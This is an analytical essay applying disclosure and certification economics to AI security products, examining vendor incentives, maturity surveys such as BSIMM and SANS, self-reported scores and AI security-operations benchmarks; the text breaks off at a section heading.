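Grossman illustrates the case for voluntary disclosure with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie, but can stay silent. A seller with three apples could truthfully promise at least three, so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. If the seller promises at least six, the buyer assumes exactly six. The seller does best by stating the true number.

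In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who can withhold data but not falsify it. The buyer responds to withheld data with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything. When this happens across a whole market, economists call it unravelling. The best vendor publishes its result to stand out. This lowers the average quality of the silent vendors, so the next best publishes too, and this continues until only the worst vendor is silent. If no other factors affected disclosure, a voluntary benchmark would soon include almost every vendor.

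*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind this result, and several of them don't hold for AI security products. The result assumes that quality lies on one scale, but Larkfield has a good programme and an agent that is vulnerable to phishing emails. It assumes that buyers have the same priorities, but a bank's differ from a dental practice's. It also assumes that competitors don't react to one another. In one model the paper reviews, two rivals both withhold information about their quality even when disclosure is free, because a clear comparison would start a price war.

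Buyers also have to know the range of quality on offer, since otherwise disclosure can damage a whole industry. Dranove and Jin use this to explain why no cigarette maker wanted to publicise the long-term harm of smoking, even if its own brand was less harmful. Vendors of AI agents could be in a similar position. If the best agent on the market still obeys 10% of hidden instructions, publishing that figure might lead customers to buy no agent at all.

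Buyers must also interpret a vendor's silence correctly, and they don't always. Poets&Quants' *In the Rankings Game, B-Schools Can Lose by Gaining, Gain by Losing* (2026) reports a study in which prospective students could read a business school's absence from a ranking as neutral. Security buyers may be warier than students, but they have little reason to notice which vendors are missing from a benchmark that started a few months ago.

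Grossman's argument covers only statements that an outsider can easily check. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world. A vendor's self-assessed level 4 is closer to the doctor's claim than to a count of apples. Any vendor can claim level 4, so buyers learn little from the claim or its absence.

Partial disclosure is harder to interpret. Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the data. The salesman shows the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one shown. Suppose Larkfield runs twenty kinds of attack against its agent and publishes the three in which the agent resisted 99%, 97% and 95% of attempts. A buyer who knows there were twenty should assume the agent resisted at most 95% of attempts in each of the other seventeen, but one who thinks there were only three will assume the published results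 are complete.

### What a test costs and who stays out

Even an honest and exact test keeps some vendors out if it costs money. Suppose that vendors' quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and buyers pay whatever quality they expect. A test reveals a vendor's exact quality at a cost of c, in the same units as the price. Vendors above some threshold t will take it. The untested vendors then lie between 0 and t, so buyers pay t/2 for an untested product. A vendor exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

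t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

| Cost of the test | Who stays out | Price of an untested product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | The bottom fifth | 10 |
| 25 | The bottom half | 25 |
| 50 | Everybody | 50 |

The market reaches this outcome in steps. If the test costs 10 and no vendor has taken it, every product sells for 50, so vendors whose products are worth more than 60 gain by taking it. The remaining products, worth between 0 and 60, then sell for 30, so vendors with products worth more than 40 take the test as well. The price of an untested product falls to 20, then 15, and keeps falling until only vendors with products worth less than 20 remain untested.

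For a software vendor, c is the cost per customer. A test that costs $500,000 in fees and staff time comes to $5,000 per customer for a vendor with 100 customers and $25,000 for a vendor with 20. If quality is worth between $0 and $100,000 to each customer, and buyers judge large and small vendors separately, the large vendor will take part only if its product is worth at least $10,000 to each customer, and the small vendor only if its product is worth at least $50,000. A small vendor with a product worth $45,000 would stay out, while a large one with a product worth $15,000 would take part. A small vendor's absence is therefore much weaker evidence of poor quality than a large vendor's.

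Many vendors that take part would prefer the test not to exist. If the test costs 10, a vendor of quality 55 takes it because an untested product sells for only 10. The vendor keeps 45 after paying for the test, but it would have received 50 if nobody had offered one. Every vendor below 60 would also earn more without the test, yet two-thirds of them take it. So a long list of participants doesn't show that the industry supports a benchmark, and some of them may welcome an excuse to leave.

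A regulator could require every vendor to take the test. Dranove and Jin note that when cost is the only reason firms don't disclose, a mandate leads to too much spending on disclosure. In the simple model above, the test only moves money between vendors. It benefits the market as a whole only if it helps buyers choose suitable products or pushes vendors to improve. A duty to publish can also discourage firms from looking for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that studies side effects less because it would have to disclose the findings. An AI vendor that had to publish the result of every attack test might run fewer of them.

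### Why a well-known vendor may stay away

In the cost model, the best vendors gain most from the test. But *Strategic disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2015), a study of the rankings that 240 MBA programmes displayed on their websites, found that the top schools were the least likely to show their rankings and the middle-ranked schools were the most likely.

*Too cool for school?* (Feltovich, Harbaugh and To, 2002) offers an explanation called countersignalling. In its example, job applicants differ in productivity and can mention good school grades. Strong applicants are worth 900 to an employer, medium ones 700 and weak ones 400, and there are as many strong applicants as weak ones. Strong and medium applicants have good grades, while weak applicants would have to lie and risk getting caught. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises every strong applicant, criticises every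 weak one and is equally likely to praise or criticise a medium one.

If employers believe that only medium applicants mention grades, they will be right. A medium applicant who mentions them gets 700. One who stays quiet is equally likely to be taken for strong or weak, and gets 650 on average. A strong applicant can rely on the boss's praise and gets 900 by staying quiet, but mentioning grades would make them look medium and get them only 700.

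The result still holds if the reference is sometimes wrong, but by a much smaller margin. If the boss gives a quarter of strong applicants a bad reference and a quarter of weak ones a good one, a strong applicant expects 712.5 from silence and 700 from speaking. Feltovich and colleagues also tested two versions of the game in a laboratory experiment. Strong players often learned to withhold the signal in the version with outside information about them, but almost never in the version without it.

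*False Modesty* (Harbaugh and To, 2018) extends the idea to pass-fail certificates that cost nothing to show. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 40. Each buyer has heard either a good or a bad report about a vendor, and a vendor of quality 70 has a 70% chance of a good one. If no vendor advertises a pass, buyers who heard a good report expect a quality of 67, and those who heard a bad one expect 33. For a vendor that only just passed, buyers' expectations then average about 47. If buyers suspect that only such a vendor would advertise a pass, they expect a quality of just 40 from any vendor that does, so every vendor that passed keeps quiet.

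A harder test would give vendors that pass a reason to say so. With a pass mark of 60, a vendor that only just passed would get about 53 by staying quiet and at least 60 by advertising. Harbaugh and To find that a sufficiently fine scale of grades also restores disclosure. But even with the easy test, a second outcome is stable, in which every vendor that passes says so. Early habits partly determine which outcome develops, so the first few leading vendors to publish or withhold their results could influence the rest.

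Harbaugh and To note that among restaurants with an A for hygiene, the best are less likely to display it. They also checked the voicemail greetings of economics professors and lecturers. At universities with doctoral programmes, 6 of 128 used a title such as "Dr", compared with 33 of 121 at other universities. These patterns fit the theory, although universities with doctoral programmes might simply have a more informal culture.

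Countersignalling works only if buyers have independent information about quality. An established security company has reference customers and a record of past incidents, but these mostly concern its older products. If it launched its first AI agent six months ago, buyers know little about the agent, and the company's silence deserves more suspicion than the theory suggests.

A well-known vendor may also avoid a test because it isn't confident that its product is better than its reputation. Suppose buyers rate the product at 90. A good result would raise that to 92 and a poor one would lower it to 70, and both the vendor and its buyers put the odds at ten to one in favour of a good result. The average rating after the test would still be 90, so the vendor would pay for the test and expect to gain nothing. If a poor result would also attract bad press, it would expect to lose. A vendor that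 knows its product is better than its reputation should still take the test.

### What happens to the work that nobody scores

Once a vendor has joined, the benchmark affects how it spends its engineers' time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has good, objective measures of output. If a worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only one, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other.

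For example, suppose Larkfield has ten engineers. Some improve the agent's detection of known attacks, which the benchmark measures, and the rest make it resistant to hidden instructions, which the benchmark does not measure. Each task adds 10√n points of protection, where n is the number of engineers working on it. With five engineers on each task, customers get 44.7 points in total. If buyers reward only the score, Larkfield moves all ten to detection. Its score rises from 22.4 to 31.6, but its customers' protection falls from 44.7 to 31.6. A company with no benchmark to meet and only three engineers on each task would give customers more protection, at 34.6 points.

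The example assumes that the two tasks compete for the same staff and have nothing else in common, but some security work helps with both. For instance, giving an agent fewer permissions limits the damage from both hidden instructions and ordinary errors. A benchmark that rewards such work does less harm to the tasks it doesn't measure.

Goodhart's law is the broader idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. Unlike Larkfield's engineers, who at least improved something, a vendor can also raise its score without improving anything. Dranove and Jin describe hospitals that responded to published report cards by avoiding the sickest patients. An AI SOC vendor could do something similar by having its agent pass every difficult alert to a human analyst and reporting accuracy only for the alerts the agent closed. On the SANS scale, a vendor could raise some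 of its answers above 2 by documenting safeguards it already has.

Averages create a similar incentive. Dranove and Jin cite a concern that insurers rated on average customer satisfaction will improve preventive services, which most customers use, and neglect cancer care, which few need. A benchmark that counts every attack equally would encourage vendors to work on common phishing emails before rare attacks that can shut down a company. Weighting attacks by the damage they cause would help, but the benchmark's publisher would have to estimate that damage.

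### When the vendor pays the assessor

An outside assessor can check a vendor's claims, but it has its own incentives. According to Anderson, the American government carried out the evaluations it relied on under the Orange Book, its standard for secure computer systems. Under ITSEC, the European equivalent, and later the Common Criteria, the vendor paid a commercial laboratory. Vendors could look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions, charged the least or finished soonest. Laboratories could in principle lose their licences, but Anderson found the outcome unsatisfactory in all of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on. Those cases came to him because something had gone wrong, so they don't show how often evaluations fail. Anderson and Moore add that some badly managed schemes have approved products less secure than products chosen at random.

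An honest assessor may still tell buyers very little. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) finds that a monopoly certifier can do best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimum standard. With the numbers from the cost model, an assessor that publishes exact scores earns the most by charging 25, which attracts the top half of vendors and brings in an average of 12.5 for each vendor in the market. If it instead gives every vendor that pays the same badge, and buyers assume that a product without the badge is worthless, badged products sell for their average quality of 50. Every vendor will then pay up to 50 for the badge, even though it gives buyers no information about quality.

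Lizzeri takes quality as given. If vendors can choose how much to invest in quality, giving every vendor a badge leaves them no reason to invest, and *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that an assessor must then reveal some information about quality. This second case fits AI security, where products change quickly. Lizzeri's result also requires buyers to be very suspicious of vendors without a badge, and they have little reason to be when so many maturity models compete.

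Publishing only a pass, rather than an exact score, can help buyers. *Certification Design with Common Values* (2022) finds that a regulator seeking transparency may prefer a less precise test, because more sellers will take it. In the cost model, if the test costs 45, exact scores attract only the top tenth of vendors. A pass mark of 50 attracts the top half, since a pass is worth 75 and an untested product sells for 25. Harbaugh and To's advice to use harder or finer standards addresses a different problem, which is that strong vendors may find an easy pass embarrassing. A publisher has to know which vendors are missing before it can choose between a less precise test and a harder or finer one.

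*Coarse Grades* compares two labels for household appliances. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the product's exact energy use. A voluntary AI security scheme would probably also publish only stages or badges, unless buyers insisted on the underlying results.

Lizzeri finds that competition between assessors can lead to full disclosure, but Dranove and Jin describe how it also lets sellers shop around for a good rating. If vendors publish only their best result, their advertising will be biased even if every assessor is unbiased. Suppose a vendor's true level is 3, and each of five assessors is independently and equally likely to award it a 2, 3 or 4. The chance that at least one awards a 4 is 1 − (2/3)⁵, or about 87%. Buyers could correct for this only if they knew how many assessments the vendor had bought,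 which they could learn if each assessment were registered before it began.

Charging vendors does have one advantage. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argue that when sellers pay for certification, a seller's decision not to buy it suggests that it has something to hide, whereas buyers learn nothing about a product from a missing certificate if buyers pay. Stahl and Strausz also find that a certifier paid by buyers has an incentive to keep the market opaque. The larger danger in Anderson's examples is that the vendor can choose its assessor. A benchmark's operator could charge vendors but assign their assessors at random. It could also check the assessors covertly by submitting a product with known flaws and seeing who passes it, much as many American motor vehicle departments covertly check the garages that test car emissions.

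### Who should join, who should leave and what should improve

Vendors with good products and little reputation should be the first to join a credible benchmark. Lowering the fee should bring in smaller vendors and weaker ones. If the fee falls to almost nothing and the best-known vendors still stay away, the fee was not keeping them out.

A vendor's results before it leaves a shared test can help explain why it left. A vendor that countersignals is likely to leave after doing well, especially if most of its rivals also passed, and to return if the test gets harder. A vendor that fears embarrassment is likely to leave after a poor result or just before a harder round. Both will probably give the same public reason, such as a wish to focus on customers, so their past scores are better evidence of motive than the stated reason. Vendors' departures from MITRE's public product tests could be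 used to compare the two explanations.

Scores should rise fastest on whatever the benchmark publishes in advance. If vendors are improving their products, their results on a held-out test, which they haven't seen, should rise at a similar rate. If buyers adopt Stage 3 as a minimum, many vendors should report exactly Stage 3, and relatively few should stop just short of it. Where vendors choose their own assessors, assessors that fail a vendor should lose its business more often than assessors that pass it. Pass rates should then gradually rise, even if held-out results don't.

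## What surveys and self-assessments show

Testing these predictions would require named vendors' scores over several years, but the main surveys and maturity studies of 2026 report pooled results. Anonymity probably helps persuade competitors to take part, though it means buyers see averages rather than individual vendors' scores.

### What BSIMM's assessors record

In BSIMM, the software security model, security professionals assess each organisation rather than having it score itself. They interview the people who run its software security programme, gather evidence and record which of 128 activities they observe. Each organisation receives its own report, and Black Duck, which runs BSIMM, publishes anonymised totals. Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* gives the totals for the 121 organisations in the fifteenth edition. Assessors observed the most common activity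 at 111 of them and two activities at none. Organisations most often had between 31 and 40 activities in place.

Black Duck's BSIMM16, from early 2026, reports three changes linked to AI. The number of teams using attack intelligence to track new AI vulnerabilities rose by 10%. The number using risk rankings to decide where code written by language models is safe to deploy rose by 12%. And 10% more teams added custom rules to their code review tools to catch problems typical of AI-generated code. It is unclear from the announcement whether these are relative rises or percentage points. If 20% of firms performed an activity before, a 10% rise could bring that share to either 22% or 30%.

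The pool also shrank between the two editions, from 121 organisations to 111. In BSIMM15, assessors observed several activities at 24 firms each. If all 24 firms doing one of these activities stayed in the smaller pool and no firm changed its practices, the activity's share would still rise from 19.8% to 21.6%, a relative increase of 9%. Black Duck could remove this effect by publishing the changes for firms it assessed in both editions.

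Black Duck left BSIMM's structure unchanged for the first time, so assessors had to record work on AI under existing activities. A firm that already wrote custom review rules for ordinary bugs may be counted the same way whether or not it has added rules for AI-generated code. The totals are good evidence of how common a practice is, but weaker evidence that AI caused it to spread.

### Why competitors join, and what buyers can't learn

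Direct competitors have taken part in BSIMM since its early years. McGraw's *vBSIMM (BSIMM for Vendors)* listed Adobe, Google, Intuit, Microsoft, SAP, Symantec and VMware as participants in 2011. A participating vendor learns how it compares with others and can publicize that it takes part, while a poor result stays private. McGraw, Migues and West's *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 8* named 72 of the 109 participating firms without attaching scores. A weak vendor has little reason to stay out, so buyers can learn little about a vendor's quality from its participation.

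Because BSIMM is descriptive, a vendor can use it without accepting a rival's idea of good security. But a common activity isn't necessarily an effective one. If a buyer persuaded two vendors to share their scorecards, it might find 45 activities at one and 38 at the other. The vendor with 38 could still have the safer product if its activities suited that product better or its staff carried them out more thoroughly.

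Synopsys' *An analysis of the top software security initiatives* (2023) counted 130 organisations in BSIMM14, and the pool had shrunk by 15% by BSIMM16. In BetaNews' *How BSIMM improves security by letting developers compare security practices*, Paco Hope of Cigital, the consultancy where BSIMM began, explains that the data includes only firms measured recently. Firms that don't renew their assessments therefore eventually drop out, and the totals don't show whether those firms were strong or weak. This makes it harder to interpret Black Duck's finding that firms with several assessments tend to have higher scores. Those firms may have improved or learned which activities count, or firms with disappointing scores may have been less likely to return.

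BSIMM's creators designed a separate tool for judging suppliers because a full assessment took too much time and work for most of them. In *vBSIMM Take Two (BSIMM for Vendors Revised)*, McGraw and Migues cut the list of BSIMM activities, then 109, to 15. A supplier gets one point for each activity. It either scores itself and signs a statement that its answers are true, or talks to the buyer and shows some evidence. McGraw and Migues wanted the signature because firms tend towards "grade inflation" when they score themselves.

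McGraw and Migues tried an earlier version of the short BSIMM at a large Wall Street bank that estimated it had thousands of software suppliers. The bank sorted suppliers into two groups, "clueless" and "clueful", and did not rank them within each group. McGraw and Migues compared the full BSIMM to a yardstick and the short version to a six-inch ruler. Christey (2011), writing from MITRE, welcomed the idea but asked whether any vendors would sign and who would keep a repository.

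A newer study applies BSIMM's interview method to AI security. For UltraViolet Cyber's *Closing the Gap in Enterprise AI Security*, the company interviewed leaders at ten organisations and looked for 64 activities. UltraViolet Cyber's *AISec Program Assessment*, the paid service that uses the same list, gives one point for an established activity and half a point for an emerging one. In its sample result, an organisation has 13 established and 36 emerging activities:

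score = (13 + 0.5 × 36) / 64 = 48%

The same organisation has started 49 of the 64 activities, or 77%. A vendor would rather advertise the 77%, so a buyer needs to know which figure it is seeing. The ten organisations span seven sectors, from banking to hospitality, which means few of them can be close competitors. With a pool this small, replacing an organisation that scored 40% with one that scored 80% would raise the average by four percentage points.

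### How security teams rate their AI

SOC-CMM, a maturity model for security operations centres (SOCs), has an annual survey report. Many readers saw the 2026 results in an article in The Hacker News that promotes Conifers, a vendor of an AI SOC product. Roughly 200 centres responded between late January and mid-March. About 10% said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and the remaining 71% said some value or none.

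The article calls this the first objective benchmark of AI's value to these centres, but the respondents were giving opinions, so two centres with identical results could give different ratings. The 71% also combines "some value" with "none", a distinction that matters to vendors. Even if the 200 centres were a random sample, the 10% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Many teams also lack the data to judge how well their AI works. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 45% of practitioners measure time and cost savings from AI, but only 25% track the share of real threats that it catches. A centre whose AI closes alerts quickly could therefore rate its value as excellent without knowing that it misses attacks.

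About 65% of the centres in the SOC-CMM survey use AI products without customising them, 20% customise them and 15% train models on their own data. The centres that use products without customising them report the least value. Customising a product may well help, but teams that put months of work into their AI may also judge it more favourably. The Hacker News article attributes the best results to AI that connects all the stages of security work, which is how Conifers describes its own product. The survey figures in the article don't measure whether a centre's AI connects these stages, so they can't support that explanation. They also don't show which products the satisfied centres used.

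The article also reports that the use of AI agents grew by 118% in a year, but it doesn't state how many centres used them before. Growth from 5% to 11% of centres and growth from 30% to 65% would both fit. SOC-CMM's *SOC Maturity Report 2026 outcomes*, posted on its discussion forum, describes the comparison with the previous year as relatively short-term.

The wording of a question also matters in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026). SANS asked 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations whether AI was a defined part of their operations. About 36% said yes, and another 43% said they used AI tools outside the defined workflow. Crowley describes the second group as working without governance or consistent validation. But an analyst without a formal workflow could still check every AI answer carefully, and the question doesn't measure that.

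Crowley gives no response rate. Of the 444 respondents, 81 work in the cybersecurity industry, so some may be rating the kinds of products their employers sell. The named sponsor, Horizon3.ai, is a security vendor. Another vendor, Swimlane, uses the results to promote its own software, saying in *2026 SANS Security Operations Center (SOC) Survey* (2026) that the findings point to gaps that "AI-powered automation is built to close". Sponsorship doesn't necessarily distort the answers, but it influences which ones readers hear about.

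### When executives and practitioners disagree

SANS also gave 69 senior security executives a parallel survey. Among them, 59% said management pays close attention to the security team's hiring and retention needs, compared with 32% of practitioners. If both groups were random samples, the standard error of the difference would be about six points, so a 27-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

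Crowley treats the gap as two views of the same organisation. However, he doesn't describe matching executives and practitioners by employer, so part of the gap could come from differences between the companies they work for. Many of the executives are part of management and may have been rating their own attentiveness. Crowley says the gap has appeared every year, but also that the 2026 survey was the first with a separate module for leaders, so the trend needs more explanation.

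Executives and practitioners agree more than the summary suggests on what holds security teams back. Executives most often named a lack of visibility across the organisation (24%), while practitioners most often named a lack of skilled staff (14%). But between 14% and 16% of executives also named a lack of skilled staff, about the same share as among practitioners.

Bromiley's survey includes a more direct comparison, because both groups answered an identically worded question. Half of 57 leaders said their organisation had a formal AI risk management programme, compared with 36% of 536 practitioners. Because the survey included so few leaders, the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the true gap could be close to zero or nearly 30 points. Bromiley suggests that the programmes may exist mainly on paper, or that the groups mean different things by "formal".

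Bromiley also notes that 44% of leaders described their governance policies as early-stage, and concludes that some of these leaders also claimed a formal programme. But the two shares add up to only 94%, so the two groups need not overlap. The practitioners' answers to the same question add up to about 100%, which suggests that each person chose one option. If the leaders did too, none of them claimed both.

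Neither survey shows which group is right. A practitioner may not know about a programme that exists, and an executive may think a programme is in place when nobody follows it. A maturity benchmark should therefore specify who answers. If Larkfield's head of security fills in a questionnaire and a rival's analysts fill in theirs, the scores may differ because the respondents hold different jobs. An assessor could ask people at both levels in each company and investigate every answer that differs.

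Another result from the SANS operations survey shows how easily a score can be given the wrong explanation. Crowley reports that one group of teams gave their technology an average grade of 2.76, compared with 2.14 for less capable teams. He describes the higher-scoring group in one place as teams with skilled staff, and in another as teams that send all their data to a central log system. A buyer would draw different lessons from these two descriptions. Only about 150 people completed the satisfaction part of the survey. SANS planned to publish the anonymised answers and its analysis files, which would let outsiders check the analysis.

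### A benchmark of decisions

Zeltser and Sounil Yu, who created a widely used framework for classifying security products, asked what organisations had decided to protect, without asking about maturity levels. SANS Institute's *The AI Security Decisions No One Has Benchmarked Yet* (2026) announced the survey in July. It had ten questions, took about five minutes and was open to anyone whose job includes securing AI. Over 300 people answered, and Zeltser's *My Favorite Findings from the AI Security Decisions Report* (2026) described the results in September.

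Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools and processes they already had. Built-in features from AI and cloud providers came next, followed by controls developed in-house and, last, specialised AI security products. A specialised vendor's main competitor is therefore often something the customer already owns. But the results cover categories of products, so a buyer can't use them to choose between two specialised vendors.

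The survey recorded whether each organisation had at least one dedicated control for each kind of AI asset, such as its models or its agents' credentials. Agents' credentials, the data flowing through agents and the software connecting them to tools were the least likely to have one. Respondents most often named the credentials and the data as their biggest worries. These may be real weaknesses, but the survey's wording makes the size of the problem uncertain. A company that protects agents' credentials well with its ordinary identity system might report no dedicated control, while one with a poor specialised product would report having one.

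One in eight respondents said their organisation hadn't yet decided who was accountable for securing AI. These respondents were about twice as likely to report no dedicated controls as those whose chief information security officer was accountable. The undecided group has only about 40 people, and organisations that are new to AI may lack both an owner and controls. Readers can't tell how many respondents work for the same company, because answers are anonymous and anyone could take part. Zeltser and Yu published the survey questions and the data, so a company can still compare itself using the same wording.

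### Whether the figures can be combined

Averaging surveys on similar subjects can be misleading. The share of teams that use AI products without customising them is 65% in the SOC-CMM survey and 38% in the SANS survey. The SOC-CMM categories add up to 100%, but the SANS categories add up to 89%, so the SANS total may include people who use no AI. Leaving them out would raise the SANS figure to 43%. The remaining 22-point gap is too large to be chance in random samples of this size. The surveys probably reached different kinds of teams or defined customisation differently, so an average of 54% might describe neither group.

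Agreement between surveys can also mislead. In Bromiley's survey, 78% of practitioners said their organisation actively uses AI in its cybersecurity strategy, and in Crowley's, 79% said they use AI tools. These figures could match by accident, so they don't necessarily confirm each other. All of Bromiley's respondents came from organisations that were already using AI or planning to, which pushes that figure up, and Crowley's total includes informal use, which a question about strategy might miss.

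Other surveys may only appear to contradict each other. Netskope (2026), which sells security software, reports that 94% of respondents have gaps in their view of AI activity. Cycode cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claim to have visibility of their AI, although 59% of them know or suspect that staff use AI without approval. A company that can see most of its AI tools could truthfully report both visibility and gaps. Both vendors can use these figures to sell software that finds the tools a company cannot see.

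The meaning of "maturity" also varies between surveys. *Businesses expand AI's cybersecurity uses as comfort with technology grows* (Geller, 2026) describes a KPMG survey that defines it by how far a business has adopted AI. Only 8% of organisations at the experimentation stage were deploying AI-assisted cyber defences. Analysts can't combine KPMG's stages, or other measures of adoption, with security scores.

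Repeating the same survey is safer, but small changes can still be noise. SANS Institute's *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (2025) reports that 42% of teams used AI tools without customising them, four points more than in 2026. If about 440 people answered the question each year, the standard error of the change would be a little over three points. Analysts can combine surveys properly if organisers publish individual answers, ask the same question and record each respondent's sector and company size. They could then adjust for differences between samples before comparing the results.

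### How far self-scores can be from the truth

None of these surveys checks an organisation's answers against an outside assessment. US defence contracting comes closer to doing so. Contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information score themselves against a government security standard, on a scale from −203 to 110 according to Petronella Technology Group's *SPRS Score*. Contracting officers read the score before awarding a contract, so contractors have a financial reason to report a high one.

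SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* (2026) describes how the contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104, close to the maximum, but received −142 when a third party assessed the same systems in July 2022. The 246-point difference is 79% of the scale. MORSECORP had failed to comply with 78% of the required controls, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the US government.

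This error led to a legal case and was probably much larger than most. SaltyCloud says that self-reported scores are usually higher than audited ones, which is plausible, but a single settlement can't show how much higher they usually are. The settlement does show that a firm may report a badly wrong score even when the customer is the government and the penalty is millions of dollars. Firms have less reason to be careful with a maturity questionnaire that carries no penalty.

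The defence scheme requires some of the information needed for a fair comparison. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), a contractor that submits its own score must state the version of the standard, who did the assessment, when they completed it and which systems it covers. A buyer could ask AI vendors for the same details at almost no cost.

For ranking vendors, the variation in these errors matters more than their average size. If every vendor overstated its score by 20 points, the order would stay the same. But if two vendors deserved 70 and 80, and their self-scores had independent random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the weaker vendor would score higher about 32% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that would fall to about 8%.

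Estimating that variation would require picking contractors at random and comparing each one's own score with an outside assessment of the same systems from about the same date. The Department of Defense has its own assessors, so it may already hold many such pairs of scores. It could publish the differences without naming any contractor.

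## What controlled tests of AI on common security tasks show

When somebody else holds the answers to a test, a contractor can't overstate how many attacks its software finds, as it could overstate a score it gave itself. Researchers and vendors now publish many such tests of AI for security work. Most compare AI models, but a buyer has to choose between products, of which the model is only one part.

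### How a test turns incidents into a score

The organisers start with incidents for which they know the correct answers. They might stage an attack on a mock company, save its logs and mark every event that belonged to the attack. They then put a model inside a harness, which lets it search the logs and limits its number of searches or its spending. The organisers compare the model's answer, such as "dismiss this alert", with the answer key. *DiagChain* (2026), which reviews such tests, finds that success depends on the length of the investigation, the amount of data to search, how the harness presents that data and the budget.

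The organisers also have to decide how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a test has 1,000 alerts, 20 of them from real attacks. Larkfield's agent catches 19 attacks and raises 90 false alarms, while a rival's catches 16 and raises 20. The organisers give one point for each attack caught and deduct w points for each false alarm:

Larkfield = 19 − 90w

rival = 16 − 20w

Larkfield wins 17.2 to 15.6 when w is 0.02 but loses 14 to 10 when w is 0.1. The two tie when catching one attack is worth about 23 false alarms. If a false alarm takes $50 of an analyst's time, Larkfield is the better choice whenever a missed attack costs more than about $1,170, as most serious attacks do.

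The share of attacks in the test also affects this choice. Suppose only one alert in 10,000 comes from an attack and both agents' error rates stay the same. In 100,000 alerts, Larkfield catches 1.5 more attacks on average but raises about 7,100 more false alarms. The break-even cost of a missed attack rises to about $238,000, and a small company might sensibly choose the rival. Any test with a far higher share of attacks than a security team normally sees tends to favour products that raise the alarm easily.

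Many tests use a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

In the 1,000-alert test, Larkfield scores 0.29 and the rival 0.57. A buyer who cares mainly about missed attacks should therefore ask for the raw counts.

### Three benchmarks from companies with an interest

CyberSOCEval, from Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, has the simplest format. Its first part uses records of malware running in CrowdStrike's sandbox, a sealed environment that logs what a program does (Deason, Bali and colleagues, *CyberSOCEval*, 2025). A model reads the records and answers 609 multiple-choice questions. The second part, which has 588 questions according to Cybersecurity News, covers reports on attackers. The models scored 23–34% on the malware questions and 43–53% on the report questions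 when they read the reports as images.

A model earns a mark only if it selects every correct option and no wrong ones, so these scores may understate the models' ability. If a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will get only 35% of such questions right. The malware range was 15–28% in the first version of the paper, less than two months earlier, so a vendor quoting 28% and another quoting 34% may be using different versions. More recently, in *CT0* (2026), small models scored between 17% and 26% on 478 of the malware questions, depending on the procedure. Those results don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

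*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from a mostly Microsoft team, requires an AI agent to find the evidence itself. The team staged eight attacks on a fictional company in Microsoft's cloud. The agent searches 57 tables of logs to answer 589 questions, each of which starts from one alert and asks about something elsewhere in the attack. If the final answer is wrong, the agent can still earn 0.4 for naming the step just before it, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with an average of 0.606. This average isn't a success rate, because the model could have reached it by answering half the questions correctly and earning 0.4 on another 26.5%.

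Microsoft (2025) reported in October 2025 that the best score on the benchmark was 56.2%, by GPT-5. The company recommends the benchmark to buyers and uses it to improve its own security products. The published scores are for models, so they don't show how Microsoft's products compare with those of other vendors. A rival product, if entered, would have to work with Microsoft's log formats.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) sets the hardest task of the three. An agent receives 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, without any question or hint, and has to flag the exact time of every malicious event. The test draws on 106 recorded attack procedures. The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.6, found 3.8% of the malicious events. To pass, a model has to find at least half the malicious events for each of 13 attacker tactics, and Opus 4.6 did so for 5.

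Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives later figures for Opus 4.6: it found 4.49% of events and had a "coverage" score of 0.46, at $17.98 per run. Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44% for $0.19. MSSP Alert's *New Simbian Benchmark Shows Cyber Defense Limits of AI Models* reports that Opus 4.6 averaged "46% success", which is probably the coverage score. A buyer could therefore read that the same model found under 5% of events or that it succeeded 46% of the time. Neither figure shows how often it would miss an attack completely. An agent that flags four of an intruder's 100 actions gives an analyst somewhere to start, but the analyst still has to find the other 96 before cleaning up.

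Kumar runs Simbian, which sells AI agents for security operations and threat hunting. The finding that models fail on their own is useful to Simbian because it sells software built around them. The finding may still be right, but the test included only five models, so it offers no evidence that Simbian's product does better.

CrowdStrike's *Expanding AI Benchmarks in Cybersecurity Beyond Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) warns of "agenda capture", in which benchmarks reflect their creators' research priorities. It then argues that good tests need data from real intrusions, which CrowdStrike has in large quantities, and that CrowdStrike is well placed to define how to measure AI.

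### Newer models, remembered answers and refusals

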